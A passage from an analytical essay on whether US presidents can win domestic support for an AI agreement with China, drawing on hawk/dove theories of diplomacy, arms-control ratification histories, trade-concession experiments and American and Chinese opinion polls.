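In two larger experiments, run in 2021 and published the next year, the same researchers tested how the public responds to a foreign leader's concession. In the scenario, a Russian leader closed one of his Arctic bases, and Americans said whether their own president should close some in return. When the United States was the stronger power in the region, about 30 per cent wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and support was 16 points higher if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and would remain so, only about 17 per cent wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture, and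 support was not significantly higher for a dove's. Closing most of the bases instead of one raised support for reciprocating but did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves where one existed.

A reputation that helps a leader at home may therefore do harm abroad, because the other country's citizens wonder whether a hawk's friendly gesture is a trick. The respondents were all Americans, so applying the result to China takes some guesswork. If Chinese citizens and officials reason the same way, they would be slower to trust an AI proposal from an American hawk than the same proposal from a dove. They might be especially slow to trust it if they thought it would leave China permanently behind, since Americans in the weaker position hardly cared who made the proposal.

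### The price a dove pays for ratification

Experiments on voters leave out the Senate's vote on a treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz modelled that vote for arms control treaties in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). They argue that doves can make such agreements too, and that the useful question is how much they must give up to do so. In their view, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, but he would have had to give up more than Nixon did.

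Their model has three people: a president who negotiates the treaty, a pivotal legislator whose vote decides whether it passes, and an endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence and whose judgement colleagues follow. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will comply or cheat, while the pivotal legislator can only estimate the probability.

Each of them judges the outcome by the same formula:

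U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of the home country's resources that goes to the military, and m_F is the rival's share. The first term, 1 − m_D, is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the home country's share of the two countries' combined military effort, and represents how much of the contested prize it gets. The weight g is how much a person values that prize compared with ordinary consumption, and is high for hawks and low for doves. Maximising U gives each person's preferred level of military effort, √(g · m_F) − m_F, which rises with g.

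Suppose the home country spends 20 per cent of its resources on the military and the rival 10 per cent, and a treaty would halve both. If the rival cheats, it stays at 10 per cent while the home country cuts. The table gives U for three people with invented weights.

| Person | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.125 |
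| Pivotal legislator | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Hawkish president or endorser | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.50 |

All three prefer a treaty that the rival keeps. The dove also prefers a treaty that the rival breaks to no treaty, because he thinks the country spends too much on arms. With these numbers, so does anyone whose g is below 0.6. The dove would sign either way, so the pivotal legislator learns nothing about the rival from his signature. She gains 0.10 if the rival complies and loses 0.05 if it cheats, so she will vote no if she puts the chance of compliance below one in three. A hawkish president would lose if he signed and the rival cheated, so his signature is enough to reassure her.

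The dovish president can solve his problem by winning over the endorser, who would lose from a broken treaty and so doesn't want to approve one that the rival will break. But the endorser may belong to the other party and benefit from seeing the president fail. Suppose that benefit is 0.15. If the rival will comply, the treaty benefits the endorser by 0.10, so the president must offer something worth at least 0.05 more to get the endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the treaty harms the endorser by 0.10, and the president must offer at least 0.25. The pivotal legislator can see how much the president gave. If he gave little, she can infer that the treaty is safe, even though she knows that he gave something in exchange for the endorsement.

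The ratification premium is the set of concessions a president makes on other matters to get influential legislators to help approve an agreement. It usually consists of more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover, because a senator who vouched for a nuclear treaty in exchange for a new bridge would lose credibility. More dovish presidents face a larger premium because they want deeper cuts. In the mathematical supplement, Kreps and colleagues show that the resulting treaty is the one that someone with preferences midway between those of the president and the endorsing legislator would have chosen. A president who finds the premium too high can propose smaller cuts that the legislator will support without concessions, or propose deep cuts without an endorsement and risk defeat.

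By the model's logic, a president also takes a risk at home by defending an AI limit as something the United States would want whatever China did. That defense may persuade people who already want the limit, but it puts the president in the dove's position, because everyone else learns that the president would have signed even if intelligence showed that China would cheat. A president who had resisted AI regulation, as Trump did on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, would send a different signal by accepting a limit. A record of enthusiasm for AI might reassure senators as much as a record of hostility to China.

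AI also differs from missiles in who holds the information. In the model, the president and a few specialists in Congress hold it. But companies and independent researchers publish much of what anyone knows about the risks of advanced AI and how far Chinese models lag. Legislators could ask them instead of relying on a colleague, which would weaken the hawk's advantage. Companies also have money at stake. Kreps and colleagues warn that their reasoning applies less well where interest groups lobby heavily, as on trade, because a president may then have to compensate many people and no longer knows much more than Congress does.

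### What four presidents paid

To test the model, Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear agreements. In each pair a Republican signed one and a Democrat the other.

**SALT I.** The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements between Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in May 1972: the Interim Agreement on missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defence sites. Critics could complain that the Soviet Union kept more launchers than the United States. Nixon feared the right enough to tell his adviser Henry Kissinger that talking to the hawks was a priority. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, demanded money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, the administration promised it. This was a small concession, since Kissinger later wrote that the administration had been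 "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs asked for. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, settled for an amendment calling for equal numbers in the next treaty. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 to 2.

President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty with Brezhnev in June 1979. Many senators thought he was soft because he had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, was preparing to run for president and opposed it. The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia with a reputation for military expertise. As a condition of their support, Nunn and two colleagues asked for real growth of 4 to 5 per cent in the defence budget. Carter had proposed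 3 per cent.

Carter objected in public that July, gave some ground in October and announced an increase of around 4 per cent on 12 December. By then the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had backed the treaty by 9 votes to 6. But Nunn still wanted more, and events were making senators doubt Soviet intentions, beginning with a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, Carter gave up on ratification. The political scientist Dan Caldwell believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

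President George W. Bush and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) in 2002 after five months of negotiation. It required each country to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade, but it created no inspections of its own. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. The administration answered that relations with Russia were good and that inspections under an older treaty were enough. Democrats who wanted arms control preferred a weak treaty to none. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 in March 2003, and Bush suffered almost no political damage.

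President Barack Obama signed the New START treaty in 2010. Its limit of 1,550 warheads was lower than its predecessor's, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. By some counts, the cuts were therefore shallower. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate. Jon Kyl, the Republican whom colleagues trusted on the subject, demanded that the nuclear arsenal be modernised, and Obama promised $80 billion for this when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May. After Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, he raised the figure to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not restrict missile defence. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, after at least 30 exchanges with Obama's officials. Another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, endorsed the treaty instead. It passed by 71 votes to 26, and 32 per cent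 of the Republicans who voted supported it.

The pattern fits the model well. The Republicans promised things they already wanted or promised nothing, and the Democrats spent money they would have preferred to keep. Still, comparing these pairs cannot separate the effect of a president's reputation from that of his party. A Republican who signs a treaty faces an opposition that mostly likes arms control, while a Democrat faces one that mostly dislikes it and would also like to defeat him. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in their model hawkishness and partisan hostility have the same effect, so one can stand in for the other. The cases differed in other ways too, since New START set up its own inspections, which gave senators more to dispute, and Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008. Because Carter's treaty never came to a vote, it is also hard to prove that he was close to winning.

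A longer list of treaties suggests that doves can succeed but can also fail badly. Since 1945, Republican presidents have signed more arms control treaties with Moscow than Democrats have and won larger majorities for them, but the parties' ratification rates do not differ significantly. The only outright defeat was of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had signed. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and only 7 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported it.

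Ordinary voters had little to do with this. In a December 2010 survey that Kreps and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of Americans had heard a little about New START and 31 per cent had heard nothing at all. Fewer than one in five had heard a lot, though the treaty was in its last weeks before the Senate. Among those who knew of it, 54 per cent favoured ratification and 24 per cent opposed it, according to the Pew Research Center (2010). Obama gave the premium to senators even though public opinion was on his side.

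Premise 2 therefore needs a different mechanism for agreements like this one. Elections can make concessions politically harder even if voters pay no attention, because they put members of a rival party in the Senate who gain from the president's failure. This difficulty would probably increase further as the parties move apart. The pivotal senator would then see more presidents as doves, and more presidents would choose forms of agreement that need no vote.

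To win Senate support for an AI treaty, a president might have to make concessions that China would object to. Carter and Obama did not face this problem, since the Soviet Union and Russia seem not to have objected when the United States spent more on weapons outside the treaties. Senators might accept extra money for military AI, which Beijing could match, but they might instead demand tighter controls on chip exports, which would directly hurt China. In the model, the rival's offer is fixed. If China withdrew its offer in response to the controls, the treaty would fail even with the Senate's support.

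### When the leader faces no voters

The theory of the hawk's advantage fits Ronald Reagan, a famous anti-communist who made peace at the end of the Cold War. It does not explain why Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 and was a dove in both reputation and behavior, made as much progress toward peace as Reagan did. Goldfien argues that electoral accountability explains why the theory fits one leader and not the other.

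His theory concerns rapprochement, meaning better working relations between rivals. Rapprochement requires a leader who can win acceptance for peace at home and is willing to make peace abroad. Hawks are better at winning acceptance, and doves are more willing to make peace. Where voters can remove a leader, credibility with the public is decisive, so hawks have the edge. Where they cannot, that credibility matters little and the outcome depends on how much the leader wants an agreement, which favors doves. An autocratic dove can also dismiss hardliners, whereas a dovish president often appoints hawks to reassure voters.

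Goldfien expects foreign governments negotiating with a democracy to prefer a hawkish leader, because a hawk can get the deal approved. When negotiating with an autocracy, they should prefer a dove, who is keener to negotiate and whose friendliness makes the agreement easier for a democratic leader to defend at home. On this account, the best pairing is a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove.

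Clare casts doubt on part of this in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014), arguing that an adversary has an incentive to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because refusing may help a hawk replace the dove. A Chinese negotiator who worries that Congress will reject the deal should want to bargain with a hawk, while one who worries about the next president might offer better terms to a dove. The second negotiator has this motive only if the opposition looks clearly more hostile than the government, so it would be weak where both parties already take a hard line on China.

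Many autocrats answer to an elite audience, which in a one-party state includes senior party and military officials who can remove the leader. Goldfien thinks these officials don't favour hawks as voters do. Hawks have an advantage with voters because voters know less than their leader, but these officials are usually experienced in foreign affairs, and the leader often depends on them for information. They can judge a compromise for themselves, so they gain nothing from knowing that a hawk proposed it.

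This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it establishes less than premise 4 requires. Even if officials know as much as a dovish leader, he may still have to overcome their disagreement. A general who understands an arms agreement perfectly can oppose it because it shrinks the army. Goldfien's argument implies that the general would oppose the same agreement just as strongly if a hawk signed it, but it doesn't establish how strong that opposition would be.

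### Reagan with Gorbachev, Begin with Sadat

Goldfien tests the theory on two rapprochements in which a democratic hawk made peace with an autocratic dove, one between the United States and the Soviet Union and the other between Israel and Egypt. The cases differed in most other respects. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and had no major territorial dispute, while Israel and Egypt were neighbours who had fought over the Sinai Peninsula. Gorbachev answered to other senior officials, whereas Anwar Sadat of Egypt ruled much more personally. Goldfien therefore reasons that the pairing of hawk and dove, rather than some other shared circumstance, helped to produce the result.

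Reagan had built his national career partly on attacking détente, the relaxation of tension that began under Nixon, and at his first press conference as president he called it a one-way street. Carter had come to see negotiation with Moscow as a political liability. Approval of his Soviet policy fell while he pursued cooperation, whereas approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose when he began to negotiate in earnest. Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for someone softer. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that his most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people."

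Gorbachev showed few signs of worrying about how Soviet citizens would react to his foreign policy. He replaced Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze, who was more open to compromise, and he promoted advisers who agreed with him. He then made concessions on disputes that had blocked earlier talks, such as inspections of Soviet nuclear sites. American officials took Gromyko's removal as proof that Gorbachev controlled policy and could keep his promises. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan feared Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev.

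Gorbachev also made an agreement easier for Reagan to sell. By the time Gorbachev came to Washington in December 1987, about twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 per cent thought he was different from predecessors such as Brezhnev. During that visit the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. The Senate approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

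Menachem Begin became Israel's prime minister in 1977. He had once led an underground paramilitary group, and an American magazine called him a "superhawk." He still agreed to return all of Sinai to Egypt. Many Israelis concluded that if a man with his beliefs accepted this, there must be no alternative. Shortly before Israel's parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 per cent of the public supported the agreement and 78 per cent the concessions to Egypt.

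Sadat had been looking for a settlement since soon after he took power in 1970. In September 1977 he sent an envoy to meet Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, secretly in Morocco, and two months later he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. Egyptian police broke up student protests against the trip. Foreign ministers resigned over the negotiations, but Sadat continued them. William Quandt, who took part in the talks for the United States, thought Sadat did not seem worried about opinion at home. According to Kissinger, Sadat believed that a strong Israeli leader would make peace, not an affable one.

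Sadat's case also complicates the theory. He launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, so calling him a dove means giving more weight to his diplomacy before and after the war than to the war itself. He and Gorbachev could both make agreements without public consent, but they could not make every armed opponent at home accept them. Islamist soldiers murdered Sadat at a military parade in October 1981, partly because of his peace with Israel, and some of Gorbachev's domestic enemies tried to overthrow him in 1991.

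### What the theory predicts for Washington and Beijing

Two successful cases can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it works. The letters, diaries and memoirs that Goldfien uses make it likely that leaders thought in this way. Both cases pair a hawk in a democracy with a dove in an autocracy, and both end in peace, so neither shows what would have happened with a dove in Washington or a hawk in Cairo. A less dovish leader might have come to terms simply because the Soviet economy was failing or because Egypt wanted Sinai back. Goldfien recommends studying all interstate rivalries, including those where attempts at peace failed.

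He mentions one comparison between autocrats. In the 1990s Israel signed a peace treaty with King Hussein of Jordan, a dove, but not with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, a hawk. The theory predicts this, but Syria also wanted the Golan Heights back, and Jordan's territorial claims were much smaller.

Neither of Goldfien's main cases involves China, and the best-known case that does fits his theory poorly. Mao had sent an army to fight the Americans in Korea and had spent two decades denouncing American imperialism, so he was hardly a dove in the sense that Gorbachev was. He still welcomed Nixon and told him that he liked rightists. The two governments shared a fear of the Soviet Union, whose troops had clashed with China's on their border in 1969. That fear, rather than the dovish temperament Goldfien's theory emphasizes, seems to have made Mao willing to deal. The theory is probabilistic, so one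 exception does not refute it, but this exception involves the United States and China, the two countries at issue here.

Later events also complicate the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Nixon opened relations with Beijing, but Carter, a dove, established full diplomatic ties on 1 January 1979. He did so without a Senate vote, and within months Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, a concession to its hawks that committed the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons.

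The theory suggests that a hawkish American president could probably get an agreement with China accepted at home. But if China's leader is no dove, Beijing would be less interested in an agreement, and American voters would be readier to suspect that China meant to cheat. This case is a better guide to the present than Gorbachev's, because Xi is hard to describe as a dove. Goldfien similarly writes that a fairly hawkish Western leader may be necessary to end today's rivalries, but that dovish leaders in Moscow or Beijing could be "just as important."

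The president might also be too hawkish to use the advantage. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (2018), point out that a hawk can profit from a deal only if he is moderate enough to make the concessions it requires, as Nixon was over Taiwan. They also doubt that success still brings much reward. Presidents make large, lasting gains in popularity when the other party's supporters rally to them, and fewer of those supporters now do. Even the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 raised Obama's approval for only a few weeks.

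An AI agreement, however, is much more limited than a rapprochement. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and their countries remained rivals for almost two more decades. Leaders who distrust each other can sign a limited agreement when each expects to gain from it and can see whether the other complies. Goldfien's theory barely addresses such bargains, but it suggests that two hawks would find an AI incident channel much easier to agree on than a training limit that depended on trust. It also suggests that a training limit between them would need strong inspections to replace the reassurance that a dove in Beijing might have provided.

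## What American and Chinese citizens say about concessions to each other

Premise 3 is that American politics is hawkish on China, which makes an AI agreement with China especially politically damaging for a president. Polls of Americans support the first half better than the second. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 American citizens taken just after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, 54 per cent called China unfriendly or an enemy and 22 per cent friendly or an ally. Yet 35 per cent wanted a closer relationship with China and only 15 per cent a more distant one. The Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, had also found broad support for more cooperation a year earlier, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026).

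People can dislike a rival and still want to bargain with it, so Americans' general feelings about China are a poor guide to how they would react to a particular concession. A better guide is trade experiments in which people in both countries respond to specific concessions.

### When China gains more

In August 2018, early in the US–China trade war, Yeung and Quek surveyed 850 Americans about a proposal to lift limits on imports (*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*). Some respondents read that the imports came from China, and others read that they came from an unnamed country. All read that both countries would benefit, and half also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans would.

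That extra sentence lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the partner was China, and by 0.29 points when it was the unnamed country. Americans thus supported a policy that would have benefited them less strongly because it would have benefited the Chinese more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning how well one's own country does compared with another.

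The experiment gives premise 3 some support, though less than the two figures alone would. The smaller drop could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two drops, according to a rough calculation from the published p-values. A large part of the effect also came from a minority of only 62 respondents, who agreed that people should support their country even when it is wrong. Once they knew that China would gain more, their support for the Chinese deal was 1.29 points lower than everyone else's.

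Yeung and Quek also tested a policy from which the United States gained while its partner lost. This was not the most popular outcome, even when the partner was China, because people's reluctance to profit at someone else's expense offset their wish to come out ahead. A president seeking public support for an AI agreement would therefore have to persuade Americans that China was not gaining more than the United States, but would not have to show that China was losing.

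### Who moves first, and what comes back

The same two researchers later ran matching experiments in both countries, surveying 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese in April and May 2023. Respondents imagined a trade war in 2025 that was hurting both sides. One government removed tariffs on $100 billion worth of the other's goods. The other then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion worth, or refused to remove any. The researchers randomly varied which country moved first and how the other answered. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

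Reciprocity means answering a rival's concession with an equal, smaller or larger one. The table shows approval in each country for every combination.

| First move | Answer | Americans approving of the US | Chinese approving of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts $100 billion | China cuts $150 billion | 77% | 79% |
| US cuts $100 billion | China cuts $100 billion | 79% | 77% |
| US cuts $100 billion | China cuts $50 billion | 63% | 84% |
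| US cuts $100 billion | China cuts nothing | 60% | 70% |
| China cuts $100 billion | US cuts $150 billion | 67% | 76% |
| China cuts $100 billion | US cuts $100 billion | 72% | 76% |
| China cuts $100 billion | US cuts $50 billion | 69% | 67% |
| China cuts $100 billion | US cuts nothing | 45% | 63% |

When China moved first, between 67 and 72 per cent of Americans approved of any concession in return, even one larger than China's. Only 45 per cent approved of giving nothing, the only result under half in the table. Chinese respondents also approved more when their government answered an American cut (77 to 84 per cent) than when it refused (70 per cent). For a president who already has a Chinese offer, the experiment reverses premise 1, because refusing to concede lost support.

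Moving first was riskier, because approval depended on how the rival responded. American approval was 79 per cent when China matched the American cut, but 63 per cent when China gave back half as much, hardly higher than when it gave nothing. Chinese approval was 76 per cent when the United States matched China's cut and 67 per cent when it gave back half. People in both countries seem to have judged the rival's response by whether it was at least as generous as their own country's offer.

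Respondents were more forgiving of their own side. Americans approved about equally whether their government matched a Chinese cut or returned half of it. Many of those who objected to returning half wrote that the amounts should be equal. In China, returning half was the most popular response, though its lead over matching the cut could be due to chance. The response Chinese respondents liked most was therefore one that lowered the American government's approval at home by 16 points. If each government followed its own public's first preference, they could easily end up with a bargain that one of them could not defend.

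Americans reacted more strongly than Chinese citizens to a poor return, by 16 points versus 9 when the rival gave half and 19 versus 13 when it gave nothing. Premises 2 and 4 would lead us to expect this pattern, but with a few hundred people in each comparison, the difference between the countries could be chance.

In the United States, Republicans approved less than Democrats in every version, but both groups preferred answering China's cut to ignoring it. Strong nationalists in both countries and members of the Chinese Communist Party approved of their own government almost whatever it did.

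Public support would probably be harder to win for an AI agreement than for these tariff cuts, because the concessions would be harder to compare. Respondents could see that $100 billion was twice $50 billion, but no common unit measures an American promise to limit training against a Chinese promise to admit inspectors. People also tend to take their own country's gestures more seriously than the other side does, so each public might believe that its country had given more than it received. The story included no accusation that China had cheated, and in other experiments accusations of broken trade promises lowered support for cooperation in both countries.

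### What Americans say about AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and China in several ways, and some of the organisations that paid for the surveys have an interest in the results.

Pew Research Center (2026), which takes no position on policy, and the think tank RAND both asked how much American leadership in AI matters. RAND published its results in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation.

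Three other pollsters asked people to weigh AI safety against competing in the AI race. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polling by Change Research, a firm that has worked mainly for progressive campaigns. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a survey by RMG Research, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, paid YouGov to ask about such a ban.

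| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 10: 37%; 6 or higher: 72% |
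| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | Which is the bigger risk: "limited government regulation" of AI companies, or strict rules that "might allow countries like China" to lead | Limited regulation 43%, strict rules 33% |
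| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful: 8 in 10; rapid: 2 in 10 |
| American Compass | 1,000 registered voters, May 2026 | Which AI chips to sell to China, asked in two steps after arguments for each side | None 58%, only less advanced ones 33%, the most advanced 9% |
| YouGov | 1,068 adult citizens, May 2026 | Whether US companies should share AI research with Chinese companies | Should not 53%, should 10%, not sure 36% |

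The two surveys on leadership agree more than their headline results suggest. RAND described the public's answer as a resounding yes, but its 72 per cent counts everyone who chose 6 or higher, including people with only a mild preference. Pew's 43 per cent looks lukewarm, but it rises to 77 per cent if "somewhat important" is included. Most Americans would like their country to lead, and perhaps two in five feel strongly about it.

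American Compass also asked survey respondents how important "winning the AI race" was. 32 per cent called it very important and another 18 per cent somewhat important. A quarter answered that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from progress. The think tank's summary gives the total who thought winning important as 54 per cent, but its detailed results add up to 50.

When pollsters make people choose between safety and the AI race, more choose safety, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the wording. Fox News offered a "careful" approach and found safety ahead by about 60 points. RMG Research mentioned strict government regulation and found safety ahead by 10, with about a quarter of voters choosing neither. The sponsor can matter too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate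 pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Americans' hawkish answers concern technology that would pass to China. In the YouGov survey, they opposed sharing AI research with Chinese companies by 53 to 10 per cent, but favoured sharing medical research by 39 to 31. Opposition to selling chips was also broad, although American Compass first told respondents that the United States was far ahead in AI chips, which may have made selling them look like giving up an advantage. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44 per cent said the best argument for it was the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, while only 17 per cent chose building the biggest possible lead.

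The public therefore seems less hostile to an agreement to limit both countries' AI development than to one to share knowledge. This could cause trouble for the plans Bessent described in November, because opponents could describe an exchange of methods for testing advanced models as giving American research to China. A ceiling on training would demand much more of American companies but would not transfer any knowledge to China.

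Americans are also open to bargaining with China in general. Days before the Beijing summit, American Compass asked whether Trump should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or "take a hard line" that would separate the two economies further. Voters preferred the deal by 66 to 12 per cent. The think tank classed 39 per cent of respondents as China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Even these hawks preferred a deal, by 55 to 24 per cent. The result is more credible because American Compass favours separating the economies, though it does not measure views on AI.

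### Wanting to lead and to slow down

The apparent contradiction arises partly because different people hold the two views. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) shows that 54 per cent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead, against 34 per cent of Democrats. The share was 56 per cent among people aged 65 or over and 26 per cent among those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, against 54 per cent of Republicans.

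But many people must hold both views. If 72 per cent of Americans care at least moderately about leading and 64 per cent think AI is moving too fast, at least 36 per cent must be in both groups, assuming the two polls describe the same public. In March 2025, Change Research also found that a majority of the voters it surveyed wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and that a majority wanted stricter rules at home.

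Respondents can easily call more than one goal important, because most polls ask about each goal separately and don't make them choose. AP-NORC asked about several goals in the same survey, which allows a rough ranking. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

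Wanting to lead China is also compatible with wanting to slow down, because the United States could stay ahead if both countries slowed. Change Research and RMG Research described strict rules that bind only American companies, which put the lead at risk. A limit that bound both countries would give Americans much of what they want. If many voters accept stricter rules even at the risk of letting China overtake, more voters should accept rules that China has to follow too.

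That reasoning fails if voters expect China to cheat. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling operation, 74 per cent of Americans, including 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible agreements limiting AI. Polls about strict AI rules that might give China an advantage are a better guide to how these people would view an agreement, and they show a narrower and more partisan majority in favour.

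Many Americans don't think their country is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent thought them about equal and 33 per cent were unsure. Bessent's argument that the United States could talk because it was in the lead would persuade few of these people. Someone who believes that China leads might welcome a ceiling because it would slow China down, or might reject it because it would keep America in second place. Rejection is a real possibility, because in the Arctic experiments by Mattes and Weeks, Americans were much less willing to return a rival's concession when the rival was stronger and would stay so.

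Americans who are concerned about China still want other countries to help oversee AI. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults who had rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably. They asked whom respondents would trust to manage the most powerful systems. The options were the US government, another country's government, a company, a public-private partnership, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership. The multinational partnership could consist only of American allies, though, so this preference does not show support for an arrangement that includes China.

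### From an opinion to a vote

Premise 3 depends on how many people would turn against a president over an AI agreement, and none of these polls measured that. A poll question makes respondents think about a subject for a moment, and the results count a passing preference the same as a conviction. In an election, by contrast, voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues.

An AI agreement that most voters oppose can still win votes for the president's party. In a hypothetical electorate, 60 per cent of voters oppose the agreement and 40 per cent support it. If 1 in 50 opponents would change their vote over it, the party loses 1.2 per cent of the electorate. If 1 in 20 supporters would do so, it gains 2 per cent. If the two rates were swapped, the party would lose 3 per cent and gain 0.8 per cent, a much bigger loss than most leaders would risk for an incident channel.

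Voters also can't punish a party unless they think the other one would do better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. On regulating AI, 24 per cent said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any issue in the survey. As long as the parties look alike on AI, neither is likely to lose an election over it.

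This could change quickly if one party took up the issue, and an agreement with China would give the opposition a reason to do so. Polls measure opinion before anyone has campaigned on the question. Opponents of an agreement would describe it in the terms RMG Research used, or harsher ones, and supporters would use Fox News's terms. In Gottfried and Trager's Arctic experiment, the even split stayed popular despite attacks from opposition politicians, but respondents could see from the percentages that the terms were fair.

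Refusing to limit AI carries a risk too. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in late September, while he was resisting calls to slow its development, arguing that China would benefit. The figure does not show that his refusal caused the disapproval, since many of those people disapprove of nearly everything he does. But it makes it hard to argue that talking tough about the race with China had protected him.

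### What Chinese citizens say

The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. They worked with a Chinese survey company and set quotas so that the sample matched the population by age, gender and region. In the Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents agreed that the United States was a threat to China's national security, up from 61 per cent in a smaller trial survey in summer 2025. Respondents rated their feelings towards the United States at an average of 34 on a scale from 0 to 100.

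Yet majorities said that the two countries had common interests in areas where they compete: trade and economics (75 per cent), global security (71 per cent) and technological innovation (68 per cent). Only 29 per cent saw a common interest in education, which diplomats usually treat as a safe subject. An AI safety agreement would involve both security and technology, so these answers are mildly encouraging, although seeing a common interest in innovation is very different from accepting a limit on it. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports similarly mixed views from an earlier survey, held from April to June 2025. Only 17 per cent of Chinese saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

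Most Chinese respondents expected China to bargain with the United States as an equal. In The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 57 per cent predicted a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs on both sides. Another 29 per cent thought the United States would make great concessions, and 5 per cent thought China would. If the United States started a new trade war, 62 per cent wanted their government to retaliate even if this hurt China's economy.

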